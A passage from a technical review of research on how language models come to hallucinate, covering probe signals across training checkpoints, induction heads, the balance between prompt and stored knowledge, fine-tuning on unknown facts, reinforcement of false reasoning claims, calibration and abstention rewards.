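| Fine-tuning on the tested checkpoints | 0.898 | 0.827 |

Copying old confidence values scores 0.846 on the full set, although it uses no information about the newer checkpoint. On the contrast sets, the estimator fine-tuned on earlier checkpoints did worse than a rule that gives later checkpoints higher confidence. The estimator had still learned something about the model's knowledge, since it gave the correct answer the higher confidence about 64% of the time on a measure that weights facts gained and lost equally. The estimator trained on the tested checkpoints did so only about 69%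 of the time.

Training on several checkpoints at once helped, raising the early estimator's contrast-set score from 0.642 to 0.806 for Marin 8B. Estimators also transferred better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. On all TriviaQA questions, one trained at 10% of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining scored 0.870 on the final checkpoint, while one trained on the final checkpoint scored 0.671 at 10%. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues suggest that internal features tend to persist once they form, so an early estimator can keep using the ones it learned, while a late one may rely on features that had not yet formed at earlier checkpoints.

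*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. Probes trained on early checkpoints of Apertus-8B still had AUC scores of 0.716 to 0.768 on later ones, which the paper attributes to a stable link between activations and correctness. Stable question difficulty could also explain such scores, as the copied estimates in the table show.

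### Hallucination signals in models of different sizes

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested probes on seven fully trained models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The study compares models of different sizes and does not follow any model through training. Each model answered 500 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers used the probes to predict which answers were wrong. They compared the probes with a simpler detector based on the probability the model gave to its own answer.

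| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Probe AUC | Answer-probability AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 10% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
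| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that models below 400 million parameters have no reliable hallucination signal. But their probe did not improve steadily with model size, and it did better on GPT-2 Small than on Pythia-6.9B, which is about 60 times larger. From 410 million parameters upward, the probability the model gave its answer was always a better detector than the probe. The probe can, however, flag a question before the model writes anything, and in Pythia-1.4B the signal was strongest at that point.

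Roy and colleagues also tried steering the models with the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. They tested six strengths on each model, and none of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

### Why the signal need not reduce false output

Steering helped Llama 3 8B in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment but failed in Roy and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the tasks differ. Llama had probably stored which languages the people spoke, and the false sentences had lowered the probability of the correct language. A model that misses a trivia question may never have stored the answer, and a direction that marks its answer as probably wrong does not supply the right one. Roy and colleagues shifted the activations at only one position and in one layer at a time, so another form of steering might still work.

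Pretraining also does not train a model to use the truth signal to be honest. In the four-token task, the signal lowers the loss by making the model less likely to predict the stored fact after a false statement. This makes the model better at predicting unreliable text, and the same ability would help it continue a page of conspiracy theories with another false claim.

A model's activations can contain information that its output does not reflect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to judge whether candidate answers were valid. It replied "yes" in all 1,200 trials, although the correct reply was "no" in half of them. A probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time.

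This gap can widen during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B prompts that assigned tasks to several names and then asked for one name's task. Between step 1,000 and the final checkpoint, errors fell only from 330 to 272 in 400 trials, but the share of errors in which a probe could identify the right task rose from 23% to 83%. In a related test, steering the model toward the probe's choice corrected 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 174 of 271 at the final checkpoint. Unlike Roy and colleagues' probes, these identified a specific answer, which was in the prompt.

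A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model does not use in its answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered OLMo 3 32B's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance (11%). By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even in the untrained network, the probe was right 37% of the time.

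## How models learn to answer from the prompt

To answer from a prompt, a model has to find the relevant words and carry them to the position where the answer begins. Models learn a simple form of this early in pretraining. Later, as they store more facts in their weights, they may stop using the prompt when it contradicts those facts.

### Induction heads

The simplest known mechanism is a pair of attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed this mechanism through the training of 34 transformers. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector, so the vector for "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to "sat" because it followed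 "cat" earlier, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This rule works even on random tokens, so it requires no knowledge of the text's subject.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models use context by comparing their loss at the 50th token of a text with their loss at the 500th, where they have more text to draw on. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By about 5 billion it had risen to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed while the difference was rising. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

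The new ability also caused new errors. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest in small models. An induction head needs a second layer, and one-layer models never gained much from context. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each attention key mixed the current token with the previous one,

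new key at j = s · key at j + (1 − s) · key at j − 1

where the model learns the share s. With this change, one layer is enough to match on the preceding token. One-layer models now learned to use context, and deeper models learned it earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all the benefit of context. For large models the evidence is only correlational, from about 15 checkpoints per run. The constant score after 5 billion tokens could also hide later changes in how a model uses its context.

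### From the scene to the word

An induction head repeats a token that is already in the text. In their research on symbol grounding, Wu and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the evidence and the answer are different tokens. They trained models on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene. Each word had two unrelated entries in the vocabulary, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn the connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

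In one test, the note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". Wu and colleagues measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", which is another name for the loss on that word. They then replaced "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy", and measured it again. The benefit of the matching scene is

gain = log [ P(spoken word | matching scene) / P(spoken word | different scene) ]

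averaged over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each and all 99 other nouns as replacements. None of the contexts appeared in training.

In transformers, surprisal with the matching scene fell throughout training, while surprisal with a different scene soon levelled off. At first, the gain from the matching scene became more closely related to how often the two forms of a word occurred near each other in the training text. This relationship later weakened although the gain kept growing, so co-occurrence alone can't explain what the models learned.

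In a 12-layer transformer, the effect was traced to "aggregate heads", mostly in layers 7 and 8. These heads carry information from the scene word to the position just before the spoken word. A test of whether the model needs them compared zeroing their output with zeroing the output of the same number of random heads.

| Training step | Aggregate heads, on average | Surprisal, intact model | Random heads off | Aggregate heads off |
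|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

If the logarithm is natural, the increase from 4.77 to 5.62 means the correct word became less than half as likely. The model also had "gather heads" in layers 3 and 4, which collect information at the scene word, but removing them did no harm in this task.

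The pattern also appeared, more weakly, when photographs replaced the written notes. At the last checkpoint, removing the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while removing random heads raised it to 8.11.

One-directional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, showed almost no gain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs compressing earlier text into the summary and having no way to look up an earlier token by its content. Compression alone can't be the reason, because Mamba-2, a newer design that also keeps a fixed-size summary, learned the task.

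In the main experiment, the "scene" is text, so the model connects one symbol with another. Wu and colleagues accept that this version can be seen as a study of symbol binding. The version with photographs is closer to Harnad's idea of linking words to the world. Both versions support prompt grounding in a limited sense, because the models learned to find the relevant item in their context and use it to choose a word. The scene never contradicted a fact the model had stored, so the results don't show which one a model would use if they conflicted. The researchers suggest that aggregate heads could help predict hallucinations before a model answers, but they did not test this.

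### Context strategies that disappear

A model that has learned what a word usually means has less need to infer its meaning from the sentence. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) examined this in MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. In "The dog is happy", a model can identify "dog" as a noun from its position or from memory. The study replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so that only position could identify them, and used a probe to check whether the activations still distinguished noun from adjective.

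The probe did well early in training, but its accuracy fell to chance by the end. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", where a word's position conflicts with the model's memory of it, the activations came to reflect memory. The benefit of context also faded faster for common words than for rare ones. Anand and colleagues found a similar loss with random tokens in Pythia-1.4B.

A fully trained model rarely encounters a word whose vector is random, so this result does not mean that it stops using context for ordinary words. In Anand and colleagues' artificial task, models kept some ability to use context for familiar words after losing it for random ones. However, Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that long training can also weaken a model's use of context for familiar items. Anand and colleagues preserved both memory and context use in their task by repeatedly resetting the word vectors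 during the first part of training. The models then used memory for common words and context for rare or new ones.

### Repetition, errors and rare facts

The training text affects which source a model relies on. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, adapted the invented biographies of Zucchet and colleagues to study this. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 50,000 people and gave it three tests:

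- **Recall:** the model completes a sentence about a person from its training data, with no other text in the prompt.
- **Reading:** the prompt contains biographies of three people the model has never encountered, and it has to complete a sentence about one of them.
- **Conflict:** the prompt contains an altered biography of a person from the training data, so the model has to choose between the new value and the stored one.

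When each training document stated a fact only once, the model learned to recall facts from training but not to use facts from the prompt. Kim and colleagues put two differently worded biographies of each of three people into one document and shuffled the paragraphs, so that the model could predict the second mention of a fact from the first. With these documents, the model learned to use the prompt before it learned to recall, probably because one copying mechanism works for every person, whereas recall requires learning each person's facts. But when the prompt contradicted a memorized fact, the model always followed the prompt, even when it was highly confident in the memorized fact.

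A few errors in the documents changed this. The researchers replaced 1% of the values in the earlier biography with random ones, so copying from it could be right at most 99% of the time. Once recall became more reliable than copying, the model began to favour recall. It also largely lost the ability to answer from the prompt, and by the end of training it correctly answered only 31.5% of questions about people who weren't in its training data.

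Including people who appeared rarely in the training data prevented most of this loss. When some people appeared often and most appeared rarely, as in natural text, reading accuracy ended at 84.0% with the same share of errors in the data. When the prompt conflicted with memory, the model increasingly relied on memory for the most common 5% of people but kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%. When the frequencies were uneven but the data had no errors, the model followed the prompt almost regardless of its confidence. A sensible balance between memory and the prompt therefore required repetition, occasional errors and uneven frequencies together, although developers often try to remove all three from their data.

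Pythia's checkpoints show a similar sequence in real pretraining. The models learned to answer from the prompt before they learned to recall facts from memory, and at first they followed the prompt when the two conflicted. As their recall improved, they gradually shifted toward memory, and the largest models shifted furthest. At the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer in 87% of conflicts and the prompt's answer in 5%, although it could still answer from the prompt about unfamiliar people.

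### A rise and fall during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses, should make it follow supplied text more closely. After Kim and colleagues tuned Pythia-6.9B on the Tulu dataset, the share of conflicts in which it followed the prompt rose from 5% to 78%. In OLMo-7B, the share rose from 39% to 72%.

Testing a model only before and after instruction tuning can miss a peak in how often it follows the prompt. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested models repeatedly during tuning. The prompts included altered biographies of real people, passages about invented world events and requests to end a famous quotation with a different word. In Llama 2 7B, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The decline began early in tuning, while scores on ordinary benchmarks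 were still rising. The same rise and fall occurred in Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, and with two other tuning datasets.

The researchers tested several explanations for the decline using Llama 2 7B and the Alpaca dataset. To test whether the model had memorised facts during tuning that contradicted the test prompts, they removed every example that mentioned a country or capital, but its performance on altered capitals still rose and then fell. To test whether too few examples came with text to read, they kept only the examples with such text, and performance still declined.

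The cause was training examples whose text repeats what the model has already learned. For example, the model can name Einstein's instrument without using a passage that says he loved playing the violin, but it needs the passage if the person is someone unknown called Emmy. The researchers measured how well the model could predict each answer without the passage and removed the quarter of examples it predicted best. Training on the rest barely reduced the model's reliance on context.

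A one-layer model shows how such examples could first have little effect and later reverse the trend. Given a context such as "Bangkok", a subject "Thailand" and a relation "capital", its scores for possible answers are

scores = a_c · v(context) + a_s · v(subject) + a_r · v(relation)

where each a is an attention weight and each v is a vector of scores from one token. At the start of tuning, examples about unfamiliar subjects have the highest loss, and they push attention toward the context. Once the model reads them correctly, their loss is small. The remaining pressure comes from familiar subjects, where v(subject) already favours the right answer, so attention moves back to the subject. If a new prompt then gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, the model is more likely to answer Bangkok. The proof covers two training steps under simplifying assumptions, but average attention to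 the context in Llama 2 7B also rose and then fell.

Adding examples with altered facts helped only with similar conflicts. For Alpaca, the added examples improved results on altered biographies but not on quotations, and accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, dropped from 76% to 62%.

The wording of the false information also matters. *Rewired or Gated?* (September 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families. When the prompt briefly substituted a false claim without supporting it, the tuned models followed the claim less than the base models did. When a coherent passage supported the false claim, both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time. Results for one kind of conflict therefore don't establish that instruction tuning generally increases or decreases reliance on the prompt.

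### Copying from the wrong example

A model can also use the prompt and still answer incorrectly, as with "Mrs Potter". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, studied such errors with invented word endings. A prompt might define "-il" as small, "-or" as big, "-um" as one and "-nak" as many, then show three of the four combinations: gib-il-um for small and one, vok-il-nak for small and many, and zud-or-um for big and one. The model must then add the endings for big and many to "wug". The correct answer is wug-or-nak, but a model that copies the endings of the closest example would answer wug-or-um.

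Six of 17 models clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one and three were in between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, the researchers blocked attention to one part at a time and measured the change in

m = log P(correct answer) − log P(copied answer)

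Early in OLMo-2-7B's pretraining, blocking "-um" in the closest example changed m more than blocking "many" in the question. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model's accuracy at choosing among all four combinations did not pass the chance level of 25% until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the correct form without being given options at about 3.6 trillion. The induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models formed within 5 billion tokens, so learning to copy is only a small part of learning to use a prompt.

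This order was not universal. Yang and colleagues examined 16 other series of checkpoints, and only four ended above the study's accuracy criterion. Two of these four, including OLMo-3-7B, clearly showed the same order. But an older OLMo run switched back and forth, and its lasting switch came only after accuracy had begun to rise.

Suppressing copying was not enough to produce correct answers. In a 360-million-parameter model, the researchers penalised ten copying heads until the heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Practice worked much better. The researchers continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 3% of its text replaced by documents that define endings and then ask for them. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the probability fell from 82% to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct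 form 56% of the time. When larger models got similar practice, the gains did not reliably extend to other tasks that require combining rules, so a model may need to practise each way of using a prompt separately.

### Longer contexts and stored knowledge

More text in the context can reduce a model's need to store facts. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books. They varied how much text a model could process at once, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. At every model size, scores on closed-book multiple-choice tests improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined. When they kept the long sequences but removed the useful long-range context, both the improvement and the decline disappeared.

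They explain the decline with a bound on what the weights have to store. Let I(k) be the least information about the task that the weights must hold to reach a given error rate when the model sees k tokens. For a longer context of m tokens,

I(m) ≤ I(k)

because a model with more context can always ignore the extra text. The bound shows that a model can store less without making more errors, but not that training actually leads it to do so. The closed-book decline also has another possible cause. The tests consist of short questions, and the researchers found evidence that the best training length depends partly on the length of the test items.

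Uzunoglu and colleagues avoided that problem in a fine-tuning experiment by keeping the number of documents constant. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, law, economics and psychology, each accompanied by eight documents. In different runs, none, four or all eight came from the question's field. Models trained with more relevant documents became better at using documents that supported the right answer. They also became worse at answering without documents and easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer.

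When the researchers then trained only the feed-forward layers, the models did better without documents and lost less accuracy when documents were misleading. Training only the attention layers made the models better at using helpful documents but easier to mislead. This fits the roles of the two kinds of layer in factual recall. Lee, Yoon and colleagues likewise report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that tuning with supplied text makes models depend more on that text and less on stored knowledge.

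### When an answer contradicts the document

Suppose a company has a new director, and a user gives a model the announcement and asks who runs the company. If the model names the former director, it may have failed to find the right sentence, copied a name from the wrong one, or read the correct name but still given the one stored in its weights. Asking about an invented company with a similar announcement would help separate these causes. If the model answers that question correctly, it can read such a document, and stored knowledge probably caused the original error. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of error is more likely when the former director appeared often in the training text.

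*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when a model's stored knowledge conflicts with the supplied text, the model relies on its stored knowledge more often as the text gets longer.

A model trained to always follow the document would repeat the document's mistakes. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the document and the model's stored knowledge do little harm in tasks that require little knowledge, but that stronger reliance on context can hurt when the model should use what it already knows. These conflicts can also distort measurements of hallucination, because many evaluations use a language model as the judge, and the judge's stored knowledge can bias its verdicts. If the judge has also learned the former director's name, it may mark the document's answer as wrong and accept the outdated one.

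## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to hallucination

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it can greatly change how often a model hallucinates. It affects which facts the model recalls and how readily it answers when it is likely to be wrong.

### Learning facts the model did not know

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on new invented people, the models quickly lost facts about the old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) looked for a related effect with real facts in PaLM 2-S, a much larger Google model.

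They first had to find out which facts the model already knew. They used questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" (the answer is Hubbard County) and put each one to the model ten times, with different example questions in the prompt. Each time they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

- Highly known (24% of questions): the most likely answer was right all ten times.
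- Maybe known (23%): the most likely answer was right some of the time.
- Weakly known (17%): the most likely answer was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was right.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of facts it didn't already know, then tested it on other questions. The model always had to answer, so whenever it no longer gave the right answer to a question, it hallucinated one.

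The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs the model had fitted every example and was less accurate. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

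Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results from all their datasets with a linear equation,

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, each as a share of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, fitting all of that half costs about 4 points, close to the observed decline. The harm also reached kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, where the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founder of an organisation.

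The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on a single category of facts.

| Fine-tuning data | All questions, at the peak | All questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known questions, at the peak | Highly known questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
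| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model missed almost half of the questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. The most useful examples were facts it recalled only some of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its stored knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that suggests a different mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

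Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. In the dataset where half the facts were unknown, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. At the peak, it answered 58.7% of the questions, so it was right on 36% of all questions and wrong on 22%. Without the replacement, it was right on 43% and wrong on 57%.

The study covers only one model, and 50 epochs is much longer than a typical fine-tuning run. Its advice is to stop training early or leave unknown facts out of the fine-tuning data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 likewise matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

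### False claims that earn a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before each answer, but the score usually depends only on the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal studied what happens to false claims in the chain of thought in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026). In their example, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and finishes with the right answer, "Mount Everest". The reward applies to the whole text, including the false claim about Arizona.

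The experiments trained six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. For TriviaQA, training started from the developers' finished models. For QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles, base models were trained on the texts and fine-tuned on example answers before reinforcement learning began. The models had to answer from memory. Each set had 3,609 questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

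During reinforcement learning, a model wrote eight attempts at each question, and an algorithm called GRPO scored each attempt relative to the other seven. Atmakuru and Goyal saved the starting model, then eight checkpoints at equal intervals during one pass through the questions. Each question came up only once, so they could tell which two checkpoints each attempt fell between.

For each question, GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false claim in the reasoning of one attempt that had the right final answer. It checked claims against the original story for QuALITY and against web searches for TriviaQA. A manual check of 200 TriviaQA claims confirmed that 98% were false.

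They then turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest located?", with the false claim and three other options. Recall is the share of these questions on which a checkpoint picks the false claim. The memorisation score is

score = average recall at all later checkpoints − recall at the last checkpoint before the claim

For a claim written between the third and fourth checkpoints, the baseline comes from the third checkpoint and the average from the fourth through eighth. The table shows the scores in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

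| Source of the false claims | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the right final answer | +5.7 | +4.0 |
| The same, trained with another algorithm (PPO) | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | +5.1 | – |
| Attempts at questions outside the training set | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Attempts with a wrong final answer | −0.2 | −2.0 |

Recall of the rewarded claims rose by an average of 4.8 points over both datasets, compared with 0.2 points for claims about questions outside the training set. That difference alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because the models had no reinforcement learning on the outside questions. Attempts with wrong final answers are a better control because they also came from training, and recall of their false claims stayed about level or fell. Shuffling the options or replacing the incorrect alternatives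 barely changed the results.

Retracting a claim did not help on TriviaQA, where recall rose by 3.8 points for claims the model had retracted and by 3.9 points for the others. The automatic retraction labels were right about 90% of the time, so labelling errors could hide a small difference but not a large one.

The effect was strongest on hard questions, and the way GRPO compares attempts offers an explanation. If a share p of the attempts is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, each correct attempt receives the weight

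(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

A correct attempt gets a weight of 2.6 if it is the only correct one in eight, and 0.38 if seven of the eight are correct. Training therefore reinforces a false claim seven times as strongly when it appears in the rare success.

Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the options with "None of the above". After training with the reward, the share of questions on which the models chose this option fell by 7.2 points on average. For false claims from attempts with wrong final answers, the share rose by 4 to 21 points. Atmakuru and Goyal treat this choice as abstention, although it is closer to rejecting the listed claims than to saying "I don't know".

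### How much the memorised claims matter

Reinforcement learning mostly strengthened false claims that the models already favoured. On QuALITY, the models picked the false claim 61% to 80% of the time even before the reward, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. After two passes through the training questions, their final answers to the test questions were also more accurate, by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 points on TriviaQA. A developer who tracked only final answers would see an improvement and miss the false claims, which appeared in 27% to 55% of the sentences in correct attempts.

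The memorisation score probably includes some changes that the reward did not cause. With Qwen3-4B on QuALITY, recall of the claims the model wrote after the seventh checkpoint had already risen from 65% to 76% by that checkpoint, then reached 80% at the next one. Some earlier rise is expected because a late checkpoint tends to write claims it has come to favour. The jump immediately after the reward is therefore clearer evidence of the reward's effect than the long average. The probability of generating the claims in response to the original question also jumped at that point.

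The shift can displace a correct answer. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to include the correct answer among the options. On those 39, one pass of training cut the number of correct choices from 27 to 15 and raised the number of false ones from 8 to 14. A model that picks a false claim from a list would not necessarily produce it unprompted in conversation.

Atmakuru and Goyal found no remedy. A penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the score by only half a point, though they tested just one penalty strength. A second pass through the questions did not make the models forget the claims either. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest scoring individual statements in the reasoning, but this would take a lot of computation for long chains of thought. It could also make a model less likely to try out and reject ideas, which is useful in mathematics.

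### Why cross-entropy training favours calibration

Reinforcement learning can also change how confident a model is in its answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce confidence that matches accuracy, and why reinforcement learning may disrupt this match.

One way to measure a model's semantic calibration is to sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, on questions where the largest group contains 70% of the answers, that group should be right 70% of the time.

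Suppose the model is right on only 60% of those questions. It could then lower its loss by the kind of rescaling in Horokh and Rizzo's argument, applied here to meanings and separately at each confidence level. Multiplying the probability of every wording in the largest group by about 0.64, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower confidence to 60% and reduce the average loss on these questions by 0.023 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss. They then assume that cross-entropy training finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn.

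An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict which meanings its answers will have before it starts writing, because it has to change the probability of "Paris" and of "It's Paris" from the first token onward. This is feasible for a question about the capital of France, but much harder for a math problem with many steps, where the final answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

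A reward for correct answers creates a different incentive. Suppose that one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6 · q + 0.4 · (1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1. The model would then give the same answer every time, with a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. Cross-entropy loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. The theory does not rule out a calibrated model after reinforcement learning, but the reward gives no reason to expect one.

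### What the calibration experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with about half a billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, short factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

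Writing out a chain of thought disrupted calibration on the mathematical problems. Base models became underconfident because their most common answer was usually right but made up only a modest share of the samples. In another test, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The harder this was to learn, the worse the model's calibration, as the theory predicts.

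Comparing a base model with its post-trained version does not show which part of post-training caused the change, but a comparison of three related versions of Mistral-7B helps. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, but it uses a fixed set of them instead of rewarding new attempts. The comparison therefore supports the argument about the training objective more directly than it supports a claim about reinforcement learning alone.

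The theory also requires questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions.

### Rewarding abstention

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model never loses by guessing. A common alternative gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

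p − λ · (1 − p)

so answering pays off only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes several methods that use such a reward. TruthRL sets the penalty λ to 1, which puts the threshold at 50%, whereas a penalty of 9 would put it at 90%. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty, while the paper's own method trains models to meet explicit confidence targets. A reward that depends only on the final answer or abstention could still reinforce false claims in the reasoning behind correct answers.

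A penalty for errors can also push a model to abstain on every question. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question, so it has nothing to learn from if all eight attempts are abstentions and earn the same reward. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) warns that this collapse can also disable the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search for information and varies their reward for abstaining. The basic reward is 1 minus an adjusted estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, so declining an easy question earns little. A penalty reduces this reward when training starts to collapse.

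A model can learn to express doubt from fine-tuning alone, without a reward. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes R-Tuning, which trains a model to end its answers with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". If the model originally got a question wrong, the training example contains the correct answer followed by "I am unsure". Gekhman and colleagues instead removed the unknown answers. R-Tuning still trains the model on facts it did not know, so it may carry some of the risk they found in long training runs.

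In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether they can answer a question. They asked the model the question and, in a separate prompt, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for answering correctly and one point if its "yes" or "no" matched whether its answer was correct. Their algorithm tries random changes to the weights and combines them, giving more influence to those that earn higher rewards.

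The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B on TriviaQA separate knowledge from abstention. The model's accuracy hardly changed, going from 42.9% to 41.9%. Suppose it had answered only when it also said that it knew the answer:

| | Right, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 28.8% |
| After training | 24.3% | 13.6% |

Wrong answers would have fallen by more than half with almost no loss of right ones. In Şenol's experiment, by contrast, a confidence threshold removed more right answers than wrong ones. Better self-assessment can therefore reduce hallucination even when a model learns no new facts.

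### Released models on AA-Omniscience

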